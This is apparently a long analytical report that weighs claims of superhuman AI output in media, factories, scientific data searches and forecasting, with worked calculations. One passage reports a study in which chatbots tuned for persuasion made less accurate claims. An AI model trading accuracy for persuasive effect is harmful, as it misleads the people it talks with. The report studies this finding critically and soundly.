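Ten thousand stories are less valuable if they are nearly all alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some of them got story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written on average, and the weaker writers gained most. But those stories also resembled one another more than the ones people wrote unaided. The study is indirect evidence about what today's systems write alone, because it tested people with AI help and used a model that is now old.

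The web shows signs of the same thing. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on pages from 2026 as on pages from early 2023, and that the use of a set of words AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", had more than doubled. Most of the growth in these words came in 2023, and their use has risen only slowly since, perhaps because newer models use them less or because writers have learned to delete them. Shared vocabulary is a fairly superficial similarity, since articles that share these words can still make different points.

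AI output may also become more similar as AI systems draw on AI-written text. Graphite simulated AI search engines that drew on AI-written reference pages, and the engines became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). The simulation did not measure how varied human recommendations would have been. Together, these studies make it likely that a count of items overstates how much distinct work AI produces, but none of them estimates by how much.

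### How much of it reaches an audience

People have limited time to read, listen and watch. If the number of songs doubles and total listening time stays the same, the average song gets half as much time. Producers can add supply almost without limit, so attention is the scarce resource for most media.

AI music makes up about half of the new tracks delivered to Deezer on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI music in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually means that bots were playing the tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, and a new track of any kind competes with decades of older music, so the low share doesn't show that listeners tried the music and disliked it.

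More people have AI-generated music in their playlists than realise it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had none. Because a single track is enough to be counted, AI music can reach many people and still make up a tiny share of listening.

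Written text follows a similar pattern. Half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, but Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that only 14 per cent of the articles ranking in Google Search were. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which includes small-business and personal sites, and on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most connected. The two least connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. Links and search rankings only approximate readership, but both indicate that AI text accumulates on pages that few people read.

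Video feeds are the main exception. Kapwing, a company that makes video software, opened new accounts to see what the platforms would show them. Nearly 60 per cent of the TikTok videos were low-quality AI productions, as The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports. On YouTube's short-video feed, 21 per cent of the first 500 videos were AI-generated. A new account has no viewing history, so its feed may look quite different from a regular user's. Still, one Indian channel about an animated monkey had collected 2.07 billion views, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

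The difference probably lies in who chooses what plays. A listener on Deezer mostly picks songs or accepts recommendations that exclude AI tracks, whereas a short-video app plays the next clip unless the viewer swipes it away. Platforms can also reverse the effect, as YouTube did in January 2026 when it closed 16 channels with nearly five billion lifetime views between them under its rules against inauthentic content.

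### Influence campaigns and persuasive chatbots

Propagandists have an obvious use for cheap text, and OpenAI's October 2026 report on two campaigns gives some idea of what such text achieves. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), from the news site The Record, describes the findings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recirculated nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention.

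The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, apparently with local staff who did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, though that doesn't show the public believed them. But the forgeries had an institution and real people to make them credible, while the other campaign's comments had little beyond their number. Two campaigns, both known through OpenAI's account, can't settle how propaganda works in general, but they fit the pattern in music and search, where adding more items did little to attract an audience.

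A conversation works differently, because the chatbot already has the other person's attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied such conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They measured how far people's views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

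Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 per cent, and a better prompt by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the most persuasive methods generally put more checkable claims into the conversation. Here speed improves the quality of a single piece of work. A doorstep campaigner remembers a few relevant figures, while a chatbot can produce a dozen in seconds, each in reply to the objection the voter has just raised.

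"Quality" here means success at changing minds. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the conversations got worse if judged by honesty. The experiments mainly compared models, prompts and training methods with one another, so they don't establish that a chatbot beats a skilled human campaigner. The chatbots also didn't have to find an audience, because the participants had signed up for a study. A real campaign would need a million willing people to run a million conversations at once.

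AI produces media at a superhuman volume compared with any individual or ordinary team, and it roughly matches everyone else combined in new tracks on Deezer and new English articles. The best systems come close to the quality of ordinary human work in short pieces, and sometimes surpass it, but the evidence for long works and for factual accuracy is weaker. The effect of AI media on audiences depends much less on how much is made than on whether a platform promotes it or a person chooses to engage with it.

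## Judging the case of automated factories

Factories outpaced people long before they used modern AI. A bottling line fills and caps more bottles in an hour than a large crew could by hand, by repeating a few motions that an engineer set up in advance. This kind of fixed automation needs parts to arrive in the same place, facing the same way and in a known order, and it can be very fast because it requires no problem-solving. Mercedes-Benz has used industrial robots for monotonous and heavy work since the 1970s, according to CollisionWeek (2025).

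Adaptive automation still works when those conditions fail. A robot with cameras and a learned controller can find a part that has slid to the edge of its bin, turn it the right way round, or switch to a different job. So a factory's speed is evidence about AI only to the extent that the speed depends on seeing, adapting and switching tasks.

You can find out which kind of automation a claim rests on by changing the part, its position or the order of the work. If someone moves a car door ten centimetres, a welding robot that follows a fixed path will weld the wrong spot or nothing at all, while an adaptive robot should find the door and continue welding.

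In practice, adaptive robots often cope with some changes and not others. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes trials in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, controlled a robot arm. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. An object's position also affects accuracy. According to company figures in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model, picked things up with 76.3 per cent accuracy from a shelf, 68.4 per cent from a table and 45.7 per cent from the floor.

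*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared the two approaches on a two-armed robot. In the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it steered the robot using camera images, against 30 per cent for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time on the easier test. The experiment comes from a company that sells AI training data and covers one robot in a fixed set-up, but it suggests that Astra's advantage came from adjusting the movements themselves.

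### Factories that run almost without people

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build robots at its site near Mount Fuji since 2001. In the early years, the press reported that the site made about 50 robots a day and ran unattended for up to 30 days, long enough to make some 1,500 robots. People still had to design the process and repair the machines. This was more than a decade before today's learned robot controllers, so the robots must have relied almost entirely on programmed motion.

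Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a highly automated phone plant in Beijing in 2024, with a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year. Headlines said it could make one phone a second, but 10 million a year is about one every three seconds if the plant runs nonstop. Xiaomi described the "key processes" as fully automated, so people may still work on the others, and technicians still have to maintain the equipment. The company also credits its own software with finding faults and improving production, but the output figure doesn't show how much of that software is learned. It would be more useful to know how long the lines take to switch to a new phone and how many engineers the switch needs.

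Counts of robots have the same weakness. In its *World Robotics 2025* report, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and 4.66 million in operation worldwide. To be counted, a machine has to be reprogrammable and suitable for more than one job, but it doesn't have to learn or see, so a robot that has made the same weld for ten years counts as much as one that uses a camera to sort loose parts.

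Both plants have superhuman throughput for the number of people they employ. FANUC's comes mainly from mechanical engineering, but it is unclear how much of Xiaomi's comes from mechanical engineering and how much from AI.

### How well robots adapt

The best recent evidence from working factories is a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers with a success rate of 96 per cent. One AI model kept track of the overall job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written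 instructions into movements.

The job requires adaptation because loose brackets lie at every angle and the robot has to pick them in the order the line needs. Robots usually learn such skills from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone remotely operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. Assembly Magazine reports that Mercedes workers had taught an earlier Apollo in a similar way. Apptronik's chief executive told 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the model and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is short by factory standards but much longer than a person needs to learn to sort brackets.

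Gemini Robotics 2.5 also improved on its predecessor at many other jobs, if unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples from DeepMind's tests:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in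 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra was perfect at the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and at tasks with a toy piano and an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, although even a young child can put a sock in one. Success in these tests means completing the task, not doing it better than a person.

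Models built specially for robots may still be better at complicated movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, but all four did worse than one of the specialised models at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Newer language models have since appeared. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second overall in an index of robot-control tests. On five tests that it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months.

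### How fast they work

DeepMind has not published the time per task, the number of trials or the pace of the line, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), so we cannot compare how many brackets Apollo 2 and a person sort in an hour. DeepMind did report that the new model works 20 to 30 per cent faster than earlier ones, but it may still be slower than a person. The trial therefore supports a claim about reliability and adaptation, but not about superhuman speed.

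Where timings exist, adaptive robots are mostly slow. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes about one in ten, at a cost of roughly 30 minutes and $115 for each completed task, as Playground reports. Those figures include the failures. If an attempt takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, then

average time per completed task = *t* / *p*.

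With *p* = 0.1 and 30 minutes per completed task, an attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground calculates that, if progress since September continues for another year, the best model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. Nearly all of that gain would come from fewer failures, because the robot would move no faster. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks. The faster forecast extrapolates from only three months, so it is much less certain than the current figures.

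Part of the delay is thinking time. 机器之心 also describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second. The model couldn't reason quickly enough, and the run lasted only five seconds. So engineers usually let the large model decide where the robot's hand should go and leave the individual joints to a small, fast controller. This works well when the scene keeps still, but a dropped part or a slipping grip needs a quicker reaction.

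Anthropic has measured a very large AI speed advantage over people in robotics, but mainly in a different kind of work from manufacturing. In August 2025, it asked employees who were not robotics experts to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without human help. On the tasks people had completed, it was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team. Working out how to connect to the robot had been one of the main obstacles for people, so much of the time saved probably came from faster programming and troubleshooting, which do not make the robot itself move faster.

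### Who deals with the failures

At a success rate of 96 per cent, 1,000 picks leave 40 failures. What they cost depends on who clears them and how soon. Suppose that the robot attempts one pick every 10 seconds, that it stops whenever a pick fails, and that a worker then places the part by hand. If *t* is the time per attempt, *p* the success rate and *r* the length of each stoppage, then

average time per part = *t* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

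| What happens after a failure | Average time per part | Time for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| There are no failures | 10 s | 2 h 47 min |
| A worker beside the robot fixes it in 1 minute | 12.4 s | 3 h 27 min |
| A worker arrives after 4 minutes and fixes it in 1 more | 22 s | 6 h 7 min |

In the last case, 40 failures more than double the job's total time. A worker standing by the robot prevents most of that delay, but spends 40 minutes clearing failures. A person picking one bracket every five seconds would finish all 1,000 in 83 minutes, so the robot saves only about half the labour, and only if the worker has something useful to do in the roughly four minutes between failures. Having one worker look after four robots would use the worker's time much better. Raising the success rate to 99 per cent would help even more, because it would cut failures from 40 to 10.

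Mistakes also add up when parts are grouped into kits. If each kit contains ten brackets and each pick succeeds independently 96 per cent of the time, the chance that a whole kit is right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent, so about a third of the kits would need attention. A dropped bracket stops the robot, but the wrong bracket placed in a slot may go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car.

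### Finding the defects

Inspection suits AI because a camera can record every part without fatigue. But a claim of superhuman inspection has to cover both misses (defective parts accepted) and false alarms (good parts rejected), because a system that rejected every part would never miss a defect.

Human inspectors often miss defective parts and reject good ones. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 professional inspectors check 140 parts of the kind used in US nuclear weapons for eight types of defect. They missed 15 per cent of the defective parts and rejected 35 per cent of the good ones. A machine could beat these rates and still make many mistakes, though the parts were unusually demanding and inspectors in other industries may do better.

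Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts and 100 of them are defective. Inspectors with these error rates would catch 85 of the defects but also reject 3,465 good parts. An AI system with the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would reject only 495 good parts, avoiding almost 3,000 rechecks. A more cautious system might miss only 5 defects but reject half the good parts. That could be worthwhile for brakes but absurd for phone cases. Only a trial that gives human inspectors and the AI the same parts, and measures both error rates, can show which of these systems a real AI inspector resembles. Its speed would matter less, because a person usually has to recheck the parts it rejects.

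### Why physical work limits the gain

A production line can run no faster than its slowest station. A small car plant might have three stations that take 40, 45 and 60 seconds per car. It finishes one car every 60 seconds, or 60 an hour. If AI halves the time at the 40-second station, the plant still makes 60 cars an hour, and that station's robots wait longer for the next car. If the plant instead adds a second 60-second station, the two can handle a car every 30 seconds. The 45-second station then sets the pace, at 80 cars an hour. Any job with a step that nobody can speed up or divide has a similar limit.

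Some steps are slow no matter how good the controller is. Paint has to dry, glue has to set, and a heavy part that moves too fast will swing or break something. A robot that works beside people also has to move gently enough not to hurt them. Better control can shorten a reach or avoid a fumbled grip, and those gains add up over a million parts, but it won't make an arm ten thousand times faster the way more chips can multiply a language model's output.

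More robots would raise throughput. An operator can copy the software that runs one Apollo robot to a thousand others in an afternoon, but someone has to build those robots first. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed. That is an average of at most 250 a year, and each robot will need floor space, power, maintenance and a steady supply of items to pick up.

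## Judging the case of large datasets

Searching data avoids most of the physical limits on factory work. Copies of a program can divide an archive between them, and no paint has to dry before they start on the next file. AI systems have gone through telescope archives, gene databases and lists of possible crystals faster than any laboratory could. But going through a great many records is not the same as judging each one well. Four questions help to separate the two:

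1. Could people have done the work, given enough time?
2. Is each single judgement as good as an expert's?
3. How many of the finds survived checking?
4. Who chose the question?

The machine's advantage is mainly throughput if people could have done the same work slowly. It also has an advantage in quality if its individual judgements match or beat an expert's. The work is unfinished until someone has checked what the machine found. Deciding what to look for is often the hardest part of science, so a machine that answers someone else's question has done only part of the work.

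### A hundred million pictures from the Hubble telescope

O'Ryan and Gómez, two astronomers at the European Space Agency, searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for strange objects. They describe the search in *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive using AnomalyMatch* (2025). Their program, AnomalyMatch, learned from a small set of labelled images and from the astronomers' corrections. In two to three days, it scored every image in the archive for oddness. The astronomers then looked at the top-scoring images themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 odd objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Many were colliding galaxies.

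People could have done the Hubble search themselves. At one second per image, 100 million images would take one person about 28,000 hours, or some 15 working years. A crowd would be much quicker. Volunteers for Galaxy Zoo, a website that asks the public to sort galaxies by shape, made more than 50 million classifications in its first year. The Hubble search also can't show that AnomalyMatch judges an image better than an astronomer does, because astronomers inspected the finds and decided which ones counted. They also chose the archive and the first examples of oddness.

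Astronomers can't wait for volunteers when an object is about to disappear. The Rubin Observatory in Chile is designed to send out millions of alerts a night about objects in the sky that have moved or changed in brightness. An exploding star may fade within weeks, so astronomers have to pick out the interesting alerts quickly enough to point other telescopes at them, and a program's speed determines what they can learn.

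### Why most alarms can be false

When the objects sought are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an archive holds 100 million images, of which 1,000 show oddities. A detector that catches every oddity and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary images will still flag about 100,000 ordinary images, so only about 1 per cent of the images it flags will show oddities.

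| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True oddities | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary images | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| All images | 100,999 | 99,899,001 | 100,000,000 |

Only 1,000 of the 100,999 flags are right, or about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the oddities were to begin with. If *p* is the share of images that are true oddities, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags, then

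share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, one image in 100,000 is a true oddity and one in 1,000 is a false alarm, so false alarms outnumber true oddities by about a hundred to one. A larger archive would not improve this ratio, because both would grow in proportion.

Overall accuracy is a very poor measure of how well a program finds rare objects. The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of the images correctly, which sounds superhuman, but a useless program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

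The detector would still make the job nearly a thousand times smaller. If an astronomer needs 30 seconds to judge an image, checking the flagged images takes about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, while checking the whole archive would take more than 800,000 hours. It is fair to call this "superhuman screening", but not "superhuman analysis", because a person still has to decide which 1 per cent of the flags are real.

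As with factory inspection, testing the stronger claim requires a trial in which experts judge the same images. They might also do badly. A person who caught every oddity but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary images would raise a million false alarms, and the detector would then be the better judge. For half of the detector's flags to be right, though, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary image in 100,000.

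O'Ryan and Gómez kept their checking manageable by looking only at the images with the highest scores. Nobody has gone through the tens of millions of images below them, so the number of oddities that AnomalyMatch missed is unknown.

### The search by 950 Claude agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It was the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the announcement, says that Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

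The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explains why the company used agents. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note that databases of genetic sequences double in size about every four years. Conventional software searches them for relatives of known systems and sorts the results by features that researchers chose in advance, so it overlooks anything strange in ways nobody expected. Experts can notice such things, but they can't read billions of sequences.

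In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes the one brief that the team gave Claude. Its agents were to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and did each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, they recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read, or one for every 100 million clusters in the database.

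One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme's gene, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems and searched published papers for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long.

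The row of repeats resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR, so the resemblance is in the layout.

#### Whether people had already found it

People could have found ART, and some say they had. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came across the enzymes in 2022 and had studied them with colleagues for four years. The team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large "jumbo" phages that carry them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes him as saying the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, also said many in the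 field knew about these systems.

Mestre's team had not published its research but had shared it with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzymes in a private Claude account. He told the newspaper he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

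He later told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own, as Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

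Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The company had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme, and its claim to be first concerned the repeats and the partner gene. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

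If Anthropic's account is right, two groups found the same pattern independently, and Mestre's earlier work is a good sign that the agents' finding was worth noticing. His work also gives a rough human baseline. A small team found the pattern within about three years of first encountering the enzymes, while doing other research, and the agents needed less than a day. Nobody has produced evidence that information from Mestre's account reached the model, but if it did, the agents may partly have been recalling his result, and the comparison would be worth much less.

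#### How far people guided the search

People chose the enzyme family and the database. After that, Anthropic says, its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the project into two phases. In the first, a search ran "without human intervention". In the second, the human scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

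Both accounts can be accurate. The agent seems to have noticed the important detail, the repeats, and decided to follow it up without help, but experts had picked a promising place to search and later decided what to investigate further. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the six people on the paper are senior molecular biologists.

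#### What survived checking

The repeats are real, and the virus uses them. Anthropic's scientists found that it copies the row into a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data on one *Staphylococcus* phage, these molecules made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does for the virus.

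That was the main complaint from biologists. A widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. An earlier search, led by people and using conventional software, not only identified 29 sets of genes but also showed in experiments that they protect bacteria against particular phages. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, however, called the ART result "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

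It is harder to say whether the agents' individual judgements match an expert's. Spotting the repeats was expert work, but we can't estimate an error rate from one success. A fair test would hide known systems in a database and count how many the agents and a group of biologists each find, and how many false leads each reports. Agents can also make mistakes at simpler steps. In a case study that Anthropic describes, researchers asked several agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers gave the agents a conventional retrieval program.

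So the agents searched at a superhuman rate, and at least one of them made an observation that an expert would have been pleased to make. Turning that observation into knowledge about biology still depends on laboratory work, which human scientists carry out at human speed.

### A list of crystals that few people have made

Materials science has produced much longer lists. Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to predict new crystals, which might be useful in batteries or electronics. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million new structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* and expected about 381,000 of them to be stable, roughly eight times the 48,000 stable crystals already known. A crystal is stable in this sense if it could not reach a lower energy by breaking up into other known compounds.

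Chemists had searched for such crystals with conventional software for years, but GNoME was much better at choosing candidates. By the end of the project, more than 80 per cent of the structures it selected passed a standard quantum-mechanical check of their energy. That check is weaker than an experiment, because it usually treats the crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal.

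Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, or about 0.2 per cent of the stable ones. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so they should be counted as untested rather than as failures. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds, for example, contained scarce radioactive elements, so they would have little practical use even if someone made them.

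Automated experiments still need careful checking. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the predicted crystal was probably an ordered version of a known compound whose atoms are mixed at random. The software that interpreted the measurements had not allowed for this disorder.

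Testing a sample of predictions and comparing the success rate with that of human specialists would provide evidence of quality, which the length of a list can't. Anthropic did something close to this for protein design, a neighbouring field, in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its individual designs worked in the laboratory, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical design project.

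### Proteins and weather, where each prediction is better

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, increased both the number of predictions and the quality of each one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids had been an open problem for half a century before AlphaFold solved it (Fortune, 2026).

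The evidence comes from a contest called CASP, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. No expert working unaided could predict a structure that accurately from the protein's sequence, even with more time.

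Laboratories measure protein structures slowly. They worked out about 200,000 in the fifty years before 2022, when AlphaFold's public database grew to more than 200 million predictions. At the laboratories' average pace, measuring 200 million structures would take 50,000 years. AlphaFold takes about a minute on one chip to predict the structure of a medium-sized protein, not counting a preparatory search for related sequences, so a thousand chips could make 200 million such predictions in under five months.

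A prediction is still less reliable than a good measurement. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so users can see where to be careful. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experiments in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Even where the confidence scores were highest, AlphaFold's errors were about twice as large as those of high-quality experiments, and about 10 per cent of these predictions were too far off for detailed work such as designing drugs. When the database opened in 2021, confident predictions covered only 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. Some of the rest have no fixed shape to predict.

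AlphaFold therefore has superhuman throughput, and its quality is superhuman compared with that of anyone predicting from the sequence alone. Definitions of superintelligence exclude it because people chose the problem and the system can do little outside it.

Weather forecasting is an even better test, because every forecast can be checked against the weather within days. It also has a famous human baseline. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922) describes how its author, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, calculated a six-hour forecast for a small part of Europe by hand. The work took him about six weeks, and he predicted a huge change in air pressure on a day when the pressure hardly moved. He estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together just to keep pace with the world's weather. Giving them more time would not help, because a forecast is useless after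 the weather has arrived.

The relevant baseline for AI weather forecasting is now the physics-based model that meteorologists run on supercomputers. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading physics-based system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. It could produce a 15-day forecast in 8 minutes on a single chip. Forecasters can use that speed to run many slightly different forecasts and estimate how likely a storm is, so low latency contributes to forecast quality.

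These results depend on decades of human work. GenCast learned from a record of past weather that scientists had assembled with a physics-based model, and it needs a similar model's estimate of current conditions to start each forecast. There are also limits to the conditions it can forecast well, which an average score can hide. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Centre's physics-based model still beat several leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict values too close to those in their training data. Wrong forecasts do the most harm during such extremes, and the European Centre has kept its physics-based model running alongside the AI model it put into daily use in February 2025.

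## Checking whether more copies and more attempts give better answers

AlphaFold and GenCast beat earlier methods because each of their predictions is better. Someone who can't improve a model can still run more copies of it, which sometimes improves the answers too. The copies can all attempt the same problem until one succeeds, or they can divide a large job. Both methods work very well on some tasks and fail completely on others.

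### Attempting the same problem many times

Suppose that a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

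| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

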